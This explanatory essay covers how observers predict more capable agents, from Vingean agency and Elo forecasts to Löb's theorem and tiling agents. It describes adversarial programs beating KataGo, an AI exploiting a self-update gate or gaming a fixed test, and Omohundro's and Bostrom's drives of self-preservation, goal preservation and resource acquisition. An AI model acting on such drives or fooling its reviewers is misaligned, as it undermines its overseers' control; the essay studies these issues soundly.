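Several readers thought this was too close to the watchmaker argument, which infers a divine designer from the intricacy of living things. One commenter pointed out that evolution, without any intelligence, has also produced meshing gears, electricity generators and conductors. Another, in the later discussion *[SEQ RERUN] Recognizing Intelligence*, suggested that alien "bees" might build the machine by instinct, as bees on Earth build hives. If so, all such machines should look much alike, and a visitor could test the idea by finding more of them.

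The visitor also needs to know what nature can produce on its own. Another commenter compared a pile of mud with a salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron, a solid with twelve faces. Describing the exact position of every grain in the mud would take an enormous amount of information, but natural processes make piles of mud all the time. The crystal is simple to describe, but salt naturally forms cubes, so the dodecahedral shape is strong evidence that somebody made it.

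Another objection was that nobody can call a machine well made without guessing its function, since a bomb that flies apart is doing what its makers wanted. This is correct, but a guess about the function of a part can be much safer than a guess about the function of the whole. The visitor can reasonably conclude that the gears are there to transmit force and that some selection process produced them. To conclude that an intelligent designer did the selecting, they need to rule out evolution and instinct.

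### Pinballs and thermostats

The first reply to *Belief in Intelligence* questioned whether it is impressive that a result can be predicted when the path to it cannot. Nobody can predict the path of a pinball, but everyone knows that it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity is not intelligent. The path is unpredictable because, according to the research group AI Impacts, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as the disks.

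Others replied that we do predict the pinball by thinking about its path. In a simpler machine, the ball falls left or right at random at each fork. Someone who knows the probabilities at every fork, and sees that all the tubes lead downwards, can prove that the ball will reach the bottom without thinking of the bottom as a goal. To predict that Kasparov will win, a weak player needs more than the probabilities of his moves. They also have to know that he is trying to win, since a randomised player could have the same probabilities.

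The two also differ when something is in the way. A driver will go away from the airport to reach a motorway, but water will not flow uphill to reach a longer descent. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system broadly enough to include things that cannot take such detours. His definition covers any system that tends to evolve towards a small set of states from a larger set of starting points. A ball rolling to the centre of a valley fits, as long as it starts inside the valley.

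Some other processes are predictable only because the forecast rules out so little. Gas released into a room will spread out because nearly all arrangements of its molecules are spread out. Yudkowsky measures how strongly a process steers by finding what fraction of all possible outcomes are at least as good, by the process's own standards, as the one it reached. Each halving of this fraction counts as one bit. Suppose the drive to the airport has ten junctions with three options each, which makes 59,049 routes, and 20 of these end at the airport. A driver who gets there has steered by about 11.5 bits, while the spreading gas scores close to zero on the same measure.

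A commenter called Richard made a stronger objection. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. He saw nothing strange in this, since all control systems vary their actions with the circumstances to produce the intended result. He added that an observer can even detect a control system inside a closed box, by noticing that the result stays the same while the actions change. Similarly, when several people say they will meet on Saturday, we expect them to, although we don't know where they will set out from or how they will travel.

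Richard is right that a system need not be intelligent for an observer to predict its result without predicting its actions. Yudkowsky had already allowed for something similar when he applied the idea to "optimization processes" in general, including natural selection. But observers are uncertain about the thermostat and Deep Blue for different reasons. Anyone who knows the temperature and the thermostat's rule can predict whether the heating will come on, whereas a chess spectator who sees the whole board and knows the rules still cannot predict what Deep Blue will do.

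The thermostat also copes with a narrower range of problems. If someone opens a window in winter, it can turn on the heating but not close the window, so on a cold enough day the room will not reach 20°C. The friend in the car can respond to a closed road, a flat tyre or a strike at the petrol station. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Aiming at the Target* proposed a test along these lines. If something has brought many different systems to the same narrow target, we can expect it to do so with a new one, even if we don't know how. Predicting success in unfamiliar circumstances is safer when the past successes are more varied.

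### Demski's Vingean agency

In *Vingean Agency*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski makes the observer part of the definition of an agent. In his example, Bob thinks Alice knows everything Bob knows and possibly more. Bob cannot predict what she will do, but he expects it to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He does not need a separate account of her beliefs, because he does not think she is wrong about anything. If he knows that she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left.

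Vingean agency disappears if Bob learns enough to predict everything Alice does. Demski gives the example of the ants in his house. He knows how they find food, so they have little Vingean agency for him, but he usually finds it easier to think of them as creatures that somehow get to the food. One reader saw no problem with agency disappearing this way, because any useful simplification becomes unnecessary to someone who knows enough. Someone who could calculate the motion of every molecule would not need the idea of density to predict that a helium balloon will rise.

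In 2023 Demski developed this into a formal account, in which we see agency where something does better than we could. He was dissatisfied with Yudkowsky's measure in bits. To get the 11.5 bits for the drive, the passenger has to imagine the friend turning at random, but the passenger expects to reach the airport by whatever route the friend takes. The passenger must therefore set aside what they believe about the friend, which requires having already identified the friend as an agent.

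Demski's alternative uses the observer's actual beliefs. He starts with a relation he calls endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's belief about X if learning his probability would lead her to adopt it:

P_Alice(X | Bob's probability for X is p) = p

For example, suppose someone tosses a coin, and Bob looks at it but Alice does not. If she learns that he is 99% sure of heads, she becomes 99% sure too. She only has to think that he knows more about the coin than she does, not that he is infallible. Bob has no reason to adopt her 50%, so endorsement need not be mutual.

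He then extends the relation from beliefs to choices. Alice regards Bob as an agent pursuing a certain goal if learning his choice would lead her to choose the same thing, were the goal hers. She does not need to share the goal. A chess player can think that her opponent's move was better than any she would have found, and wish that the opponent had missed it. The definition also separates Deep Blue from RandomBlue, because the observer gives their moves the same probabilities but would copy only Deep Blue's.

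One difficulty is that we regard children as agents although adults do most things better. Demski replied that children often surprise him in pursuit of their own goals, and that an observer can also judge them from the viewpoint of someone with less knowledge or less time to think. Another reader noted that the answer depends on how we describe the actions. An adult picks things up better than a small child, but would probably do worse than the child if the adult had to time every nerve signal to the child's muscles.

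Endorsement only gives a yes or a no, so Demski suggested a way to compare agents. Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would always follow Carol's choice, even after learning Bob's. Demski expected this relation to be transitive but had not checked, and a reader found a counterexample.

Suppose you have to guess whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails, and can consult three advisers. Y looks at the coin and gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Z also looks, and is wrong one time in a hundred, independently of Y. X says "heads" whenever Z is wrong and "tails" whenever Z is right.

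If you hear X and Y, you should follow Y, because X's answer gives you no information about the coin. If you hear Y and Z, you should follow Z, because when they disagree, the odds that Z is right are 0.99 × 0.25 to 0.01 × 0.75, or 33 to 1. You therefore trust Y over X and Z over Y, but if you hear X and Z, you should not always follow Z. When X says "heads", you know that Z is wrong and should guess the opposite of Z's answer.

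The reader suggested that the problem might go away if the advisers' answers carried no information about one another, but suspected that independence was too strong a requirement. Without some such condition, an observer who has compared agents in pairs cannot assume that the comparisons produce a single ranking, as they roughly do for chess players.

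## Tests with chess and Go programs

Chess organisations routinely forecast results from skill. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* gives the same forecast as odds of ten to one. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76. A draw counts as half a win, so a score of 0.91 over 100 games could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The expected score never reaches 1, and according to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, a player who is 500 or 600 points ahead would probably still give up at least one draw in ten or twenty games.

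The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* calculates a player's new rating as the old one plus K × (A − E), where A is the score the player achieved, E is the score the formula predicted, and K limits how much the rating can change. Calculating a rating does not require looking at the player's moves, and the rating does not predict them.

### Predicting the moves

A chess player has over 30 legal moves per turn on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how much better than chance a program can predict human players' moves. They sorted games from the website Lichess by rating into nine bands, from 1100 to 1900. For each band, they trained a version of the neural network Maia on 12 million games to predict the move the person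 played rather than the best move. They tested every version on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves by players who were short of time.

Maia correctly predicted players' moves between 46% and 53% of the time, and each version did best on players close to its own rating band. Ordinary chess engines did worse. Versions of Stockfish weakened in the usual way, by limiting how far they look ahead, matched people's moves only 33% to 41% of the time. The strongest of these versions gave the best predictions even for fairly weak players, although it plays far better than they do, so equal strength does not imply similar moves. The strongest versions of Stockfish and of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, agreed on only 47% of moves.

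Stockfish also predicted the moves of better players slightly more accurately. Its strongest version matched the moves of players rated 1900 five percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100. As people improve, they more often find the move that Stockfish would choose. Vingean uncertainty concerns agents more capable than the observer, and Stockfish is stronger than these players, so the result does not contradict it.

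Later models are a few percentage points more accurate. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with one model that takes both players' ratings into account. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared several models on 884,049 positions from fast games. Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves, Maia-2 52.0%, a model called Allie 55.9%, and their own Maia-3 57.1%. Maia-3 does better when it has the last few positions as well as the current one, perhaps because recent moves reveal a player's plans. All the Maia models learned from a huge number of games by similar players, and an observer who has just met a superior agent has no comparable data.

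A model of human moves can also mislead an observer about a stronger player. In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of the program's 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000, which was the program's own estimate of how often a human would play it. The program, which had first learned Go from human experts, played the move anyway, and the move helped it win. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so a uniform prior would have given the move a probability about thirty times higher than the model of human play did.

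In the fourth game, Lee Sedol played a move that Google DeepMind rates as equally improbable, and it helped him win. A player can therefore surprise an opponent without being stronger.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

Forecasts of the result can fail too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, which they called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each adversary trained against a copy of KataGo that had stopped learning. Programs of this kind normally look ahead as if the opponent would play the way they do, but the adversary used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random play and faced early versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

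The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Training against KataGo with the new rule produced a different adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

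Yet amateurs can beat this adversary. By the Elo formula, its score of 0.973 against KataGo would put its rating about 620 points above KataGo's. But KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so no set of ratings can fit all these results. Tessa defended ratings on the assumption that such circles are rare.

KataGo's high average comes from positions that arise when both sides are trying to play good Go. Large rings seldom form in such games, so KataGo's training probably included few of them. The adversary could steer the game towards the positions KataGo judged least accurately. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

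The adversary could consult KataGo's network, which an outside observer cannot do. But one of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. This player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a head start of nine stones, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. So someone who cannot simulate an agent may still be able to exploit a weakness that somebody else has found.

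### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions in which such a ring was forming. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair again after KataGo had trained on more of these positions, and also tested two other repairs. In one, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type. They then trained a new adversary against each of the three programs.

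| Repair | Games the new adversary won | Positions the repaired program examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from prepared positions | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 81% | 512 |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The adversary in the first row found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The other two adversaries used rings again. Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play, in which a program may never reach the positions it misjudges because it only plays itself.

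The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. The adversary that won 81% of its games in the table won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. KataGo also learned to defeat any particular attack with fairly little effort, but it did not learn to defeat the next variation, even when a human would find both equally easy to stop. Go should have been a favourable case, since the programs are far above human level and an attacker can only make legal moves. KataGo's record is good evidence that it will beat a person who plays normally, but much weaker evidence about an opponent who has studied how to beat it.

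### Teaching grandmasters to predict AlphaZero

Observers can also get better at predicting a player stronger than themselves. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people some of what it had learned. To find candidate concepts, they compared the sequences of moves AlphaZero preferred with ones it had considered and rejected, and looked for patterns in its neural network that were stronger in the preferred sequences.

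The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games. The first requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. In one position that illustrates a surviving concept, most players would use a rook to continue their attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board.

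Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those positions, without any explanation in words, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, although one only went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts and got worse for two.

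The researchers call this a proof of concept because the sample is small. They also note that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves. That would still have made them better at predicting AlphaZero in positions where its choice is strange, but it might make them worse in ordinary ones. The positions were not a random sample of AlphaZero's play, and the researchers needed access to its network to find them.

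Some of what a network has learned may be harder to teach. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represent human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

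### Odds games

An observer may also want to know how large an advantage would make up for an agent's superior skill. Chess players can measure this with odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes 18 games that the engine, usually called Leela, played without one of its knights against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela won 14, drew two and lost two. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a match of very fast games 14–2 with an extra knight, and another 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook.

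People do better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event where the human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five against opponents with an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, that score of 22 out of 31 puts Leela 155 points above its opponents, at about 2321. In fast games with the same handicap, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela performed at 2909. The project attributes the difference of about 600 points to people playing much better in slower games.

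At the slower speed, the project estimates that a player rated about 2400, a typical international master, is evenly matched with Leela when given an extra rook, and a player rated about 2600 when given an extra knight. In faster games, Leela can often overcome a larger disadvantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead against a version of Leela that starts without its queen, while the human starts without a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, succeeded, by 20 to 14.

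An observer can expect the less skilful player to win if that player has a large enough advantage, without predicting any moves. But it is hard to know in advance how large the advantage must be. For decades, chess players took it for granted that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent. Leela improved greatly at knight odds after the project trained a network specifically for such games, so an advantage that is enough against one version may not be enough against the next.

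### Goals, rules and scores

Everyone who forecasts these games knows the players' goal. Elo predictions depend on both sides trying to win, as they did in the games used to calculate their ratings, and would fail for a strong player who had decided to lose.

The rules are also fixed. KataGo's opponents could only place a stone or pass, so they could not bribe anyone or tamper with the board. Even so, the first attack on KataGo depended on a detail of the scoring. Under the rules KataGo had trained on, it got no points for an area that still contained a few of the adversary's stones. Human players would normally agree that those stones were lost and remove them.

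Games also produce clear results quickly, and players can repeat them as often as they like. By December 2025 people had played over a million games against Leela's odds programs. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether a new idea works there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. An observer judging an agent's medical advice may have to wait years to see how the patients do, and may never find out what would have happened with different advice.

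## Proving things about a successor whose actions are unknown

Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing what it would play against Kasparov or how he would reply. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, they relied on knowing how the program searched through possible continuations, and concluded from this that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively.

Vingean reflection is reasoning about a thinking system, especially one very like the reasoner, without being able to predict its exact outputs. An agent has to do this when it designs a more capable successor, rewrites its own code, or decides whether to think for another minute. A chess player who takes the extra minute doesn't know what they will find, but expects to spend it looking for ways to win.

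Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied the problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they apply Vinge's Principle to an agent and its smarter successors. They add that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not reflect the principle. That model normally assumes a logically omniscient reasoner, who could work out the successor's every move. Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs. They doubted that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but thought proofs were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

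A parent agent also has an advantage over most observers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the parent decides exactly what its successor looks like, even though the successor is much more intelligent.

### Approving every action at once

Suppose that a parent program wants to build a successor to run a chemical plant, and that it has a precise definition of a safe action. It could go through every situation the successor might face, work out what the successor would do, and prove that this is safe. But it would then have to do all of the successor's thinking in advance. The alternative is to prove one statement about all the actions together:

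for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe.

The rule in this field is to mention a successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every". People often reason this way about numbers. For example, we can be sure that the sum of any two odd numbers is even without adding up any particular pair.

To prove the statement, the parent needs to know something about the successor's design. Suppose the successor takes an action only after it has found a proof that the action is safe. The parent can then reason as follows:

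1. If the successor takes a, there is a proof that a is safe.
2. If there is a proof that a is safe, then a is safe.
3. Therefore, if the successor takes a, then a is safe.

The parent can confirm line 1 by reading the successor's code. It cannot prove line 2 if both programs use the same axioms, although line 2 looks even more obvious.

### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper, which they announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used "tiling" for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

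Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for proving statements. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. Write □P for "there is a proof of P in T", and T ⊢ P when such a proof exists. Proofs are strings of symbols, which we can code as numbers, so □P is itself a statement about numbers that we can write in T. Löb's theorem is that if we can prove in T that a proof of P would make P true, then we can already prove P in T:

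if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

The derivation uses three conditions, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- If A has a proof in T, then so does □A.
- In T, we can derive □B from □(A → B) and □A.
- In T, we can derive □□A from □A.

The proof also uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof in T, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Now suppose that T proves "if P has a proof in T, then P", written T ⊢ □P → P.

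1. If L has a proof, then "□L → P" has one too, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L has a proof, then □L also has a proof, by the last condition. Combining this with step 1 gives a proof of P. We have therefore shown □L → □P.
3. We supposed that □P → P, so □L → P.
4. Step 3 is equivalent to L, and we proved it in T. So L has a proof in T, and by the first condition □L has one too.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give P.

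If P is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem implies that if T contains a proof that T has no proof of 0 = 1, then T also contains a proof of 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The parent needed line 2, "if there is a proof that a is safe, then a is safe," for every action a. By Löb's theorem, if it could prove line 2 for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including those that would blow up the plant. The parent therefore cannot prove line 2 for every action if T is consistent and its proofs about safety are correct. It can prove line 2 for a particular action only if T already contains a proof that the action is safe.

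*Working through a small tiling result*, a post from 2025, gives a simpler example. Someone offers a program chocolate or asks whether it accepts another program as its successor. The programmer wants the first program to be good, meaning that it and every program in any chain of its successors would take the chocolate. The natural design takes the chocolate and accepts any successor that it can prove to be good in a theory T. If T's proofs are correct, this program is good, but it cannot accept an exact copy of itself. It would have to prove that every program with a proof of goodness is good. For a program that refuses chocolate, this amounts to proving that T has no proof of a falsehood.

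The difficulty also affects agents that don't search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences like L. One of these logics assumes only that an agent's beliefs do not contradict each other, not that they are true. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

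### Ways round the obstacle

A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Adding axioms to a system T₀ which state that everything provable in T₀ is true gives a stronger system, T₁. The same step produces T₂ from T₁, and T₃ from T₂. A parent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, where the chain ends. The parent has to choose the number of generations in advance, and each generation can prove less than the one before, although the aim was to build more capable agents.

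*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. It calls the constructions clever but nonstandard in flavour.

Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" lets every generation use the same axioms. The axioms refer to an unspecified whole number κ. If a statement about κ has been proved, they allow an agent to conclude that the same statement is true of κ − 1. Suppose the parent has to show that the plant will be safe for κ steps. The successor will take over after one step, and will act only if it has proved that the plant will be safe for κ steps from then on. From this proof, the parent may conclude only that the plant will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover.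 Adding the step before the handover gives the required κ. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way. The drawback is that the agents have proved the plant safe only for an unspecified number of steps, not forever.

The chocolate program can accept a copy of itself if its programmer changes the definition of "good". Under the new definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts has a proof of goodness. For the copy, the condition on successors becomes "every successor with a proof of goodness has a proof of goodness", which is trivially true. But the program has proved only that later proofs will exist, so anyone who wants to conclude that every successor will take the chocolate has to trust T already. The new program also rejects some reasonable successors, such as one that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists.

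*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* earlier proposed accepting a successor if it provably cannot lose in fewer steps than the current program. An exact copy passes this test immediately. Here too, the argument that no program in the chain ever loses assumes that proofs in Peano arithmetic are sound.

### Replacing proof with probability

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Suppose □A means that an agent gives A a probability of at least 0.9. An agent that gives 0.9 to A and 0.9 to "if A then B" may give B only 0.8, so the second of the three conditions, that □A and □(A → B) together imply □B, no longer holds.

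In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed how an agent could have consistent beliefs about its own probabilities. In their scheme, if the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. If G is the sentence "my probability for G is less than 1", then the agent's probability for G must be 1. If it were lower, the agent would be certain that it was lower, and so would be certain of G. G is therefore false, and the agent is certain of a falsehood about itself. It avoids contradiction because it knows its own probabilities only approximately. It can be certain that its probability for G is above 0.99, or above 0.999, but never that it is exactly 1. Demski and colleagues add that the scheme is not computationally feasible.

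Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a procedure a computer can run to assign probabilities to mathematical and other sentences. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. This standard is weaker than the one for a perfect reasoner, who would never accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Someone who is still working out what follows from their beliefs cannot meet the stricter standard, because a bookmaker who has calculated further could always exploit them.

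Such an inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Roughly,

P_now(X | P_later(X) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the inductor keeps running". For example, it may now give a probability of 0.1 to the trillionth digit of π being 7. If it learned that it would later give this more than 0.99, it would raise its present probability to about 0.99 or more. It can do this without knowing how the later calculation will go. In Demski's terms, it endorses its later self.

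The guarantee holds in the long run, so an observer cannot use it to judge how good the inductor's beliefs are on a given day. Demski and colleagues warn that the early beliefs "can be almost anything". The guarantee also applies to later stages of the same procedure, which may not resemble a successor with a different design, and it concerns beliefs rather than actions.

### Trusting later choices

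*Understanding Trust* extends the idea to actions. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This definition can apply to an agent and its later self, or to a human deciding whether to trust an AI system.

The paper studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, meaning they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to every possible observation in a single calculation. Such an agent has no reason to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. But Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent has already worked out all its later choices.

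Another version chooses one action at a time, which can lead to poor coordination. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars and pressing red is worth 5q dollars, so it will press red whenever q is more than 2/3. Such an agent would benefit from modifying itself to choose both actions together.

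The paper rules out these coordination problems by assumption. It then proves that if an agent knows only that its later choices will follow its decision rule, it has no reason to override any of them. This is a case of Vingean reflection because the agent does not know what those choices will be.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. Each self-modification can fix only one later choice and cannot set off further modifications. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it, before knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. A passenger being driven to the airport can be confident of arriving without knowing exactly how good the next turn will be.

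Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned paper, lets the agent underestimate its later choice by up to ε. A self-modification can then seem better than the best alternative by at most ε, and the paper argues that under further assumptions the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Demski's *understanding trust project update*, from January 2026, describes his follow-up, *Communication & Trust*. The 2025 theorem treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work as intended, but the follow-up gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement, and he and his co-authors had earlier written that even the theorems they hoped to prove next would be "still woefully unrealistic".

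### Reading the criterion

Suppose an inspector has watched a chemical plant's controller open a thousand valves without an accident, and the controller's designer has read the rule it uses to choose. The inspector has evidence about situations like those thousand, while the designer can draw a conclusion about every valve the controller will ever open, including in situations neither of them has imagined. Demski argues in his MATS research description, *Abram Demski*, that observations of intelligent agents are harder to generalise because such agents can undo patterns that would otherwise be reliable.

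The designer does not need to calculate as fast as the controller. Someone who accepts the usual axioms of set theory can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. They can therefore trust a machine that proves theorems from Peano's axioms, even if it finds a billion proofs in the time they take to find one. The Löbian obstacle arises when the agent's axioms are as strong as the observer's, however fast either of them calculates.

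The designer must still assume that the hardware runs the program correctly, that the axioms are sound, and that the formal definition of "safe" covers what people care about. A controller with a poor definition could prove that each of its actions is safe and still poison the river.

### When nobody has written the criterion down

The developers of a neural network can read all its weights and know what they rewarded during training. But the network has no written rule that it acts only after finding a proof of safety, so they cannot establish line 1 of the parent's argument by reading its code. Knowing what they rewarded is not enough either, because the network may have learned some other way of choosing actions that earned the same rewards.

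Developers can still restrict the network's actions with a written rule. If a separate program blocks every action that lacks a valid proof of safety, an observer can rely on that program without understanding how the network chose the action. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early was a simple version of this. It worked regardless of the network's output, but it did not protect the large rings of stones.

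Developers may want a similar gate to decide whether an AI system should adopt a proposed update to itself. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. In their simplest case, the current program outputs 0, and an improvement is any program that outputs 1. Consider a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts this candidate, it accepts a program no better than the current one, and if it rejects the candidate, it rejects an improvement.

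Letting the gate toss coins does not help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. If such a gate existed, a program could go through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate how likely the gate is to accept each candidate, and so make the perfect decisions that the theorem rules out. A search program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals also fails, because the proposals can depend on what the search will choose.

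The theorem still allows a cautious gate that accepts only updates with a proof of improvement. Such a gate will never accept a bad update if its axioms are sound, but it will reject some good ones. Most updates will not contain a copy of the gate, although Moser and colleagues point out that an AI system that can anticipate its reviewers could exploit them in a similar way.

A perfect gate is possible if developers limit the number of proposals and measure improvement by a fixed-length test, because the gate can then run every proposal through the test and compare the scores. But its guarantee covers only the test score, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while true performance falls.

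Suppose a system does a hundred kinds of task and the test covers ten of them. Each update gains one point on a tested task and loses one point on each of two untested tasks. The gate will accept every update, and the system's total score will fall by one point each time.

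## What agents with randomly chosen goals would tend to do

If Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is right and many goals favour the same means, an observer can predict some of an agent's behaviour without reading a written criterion. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that we should expect an advanced AI system to try to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources, even if we know nothing about those desires. By a "drive" he meant a tendency, not a conscious motive (see *Instrumental succession*), though some critics still found the word too human. In 2012 Bostrom turned the drives into a list of instrumental goals: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers often treat these as forms of power.

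A robot that wants to fetch the coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not fetch the coffee afterward. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from making it want as few as possible, because that change would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Agents with nearly any goal have a reason to acquire money, energy and computing power, because these would help them achieve it. Bostrom concluded that even an agent that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats, possibly including people.

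Philosophers had used the same form of argument to reach more benign conclusions. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of Kant, who on a common reading argued that everyone sometimes needs help, whatever their goals, and so has a reason to want a world where people help one another.

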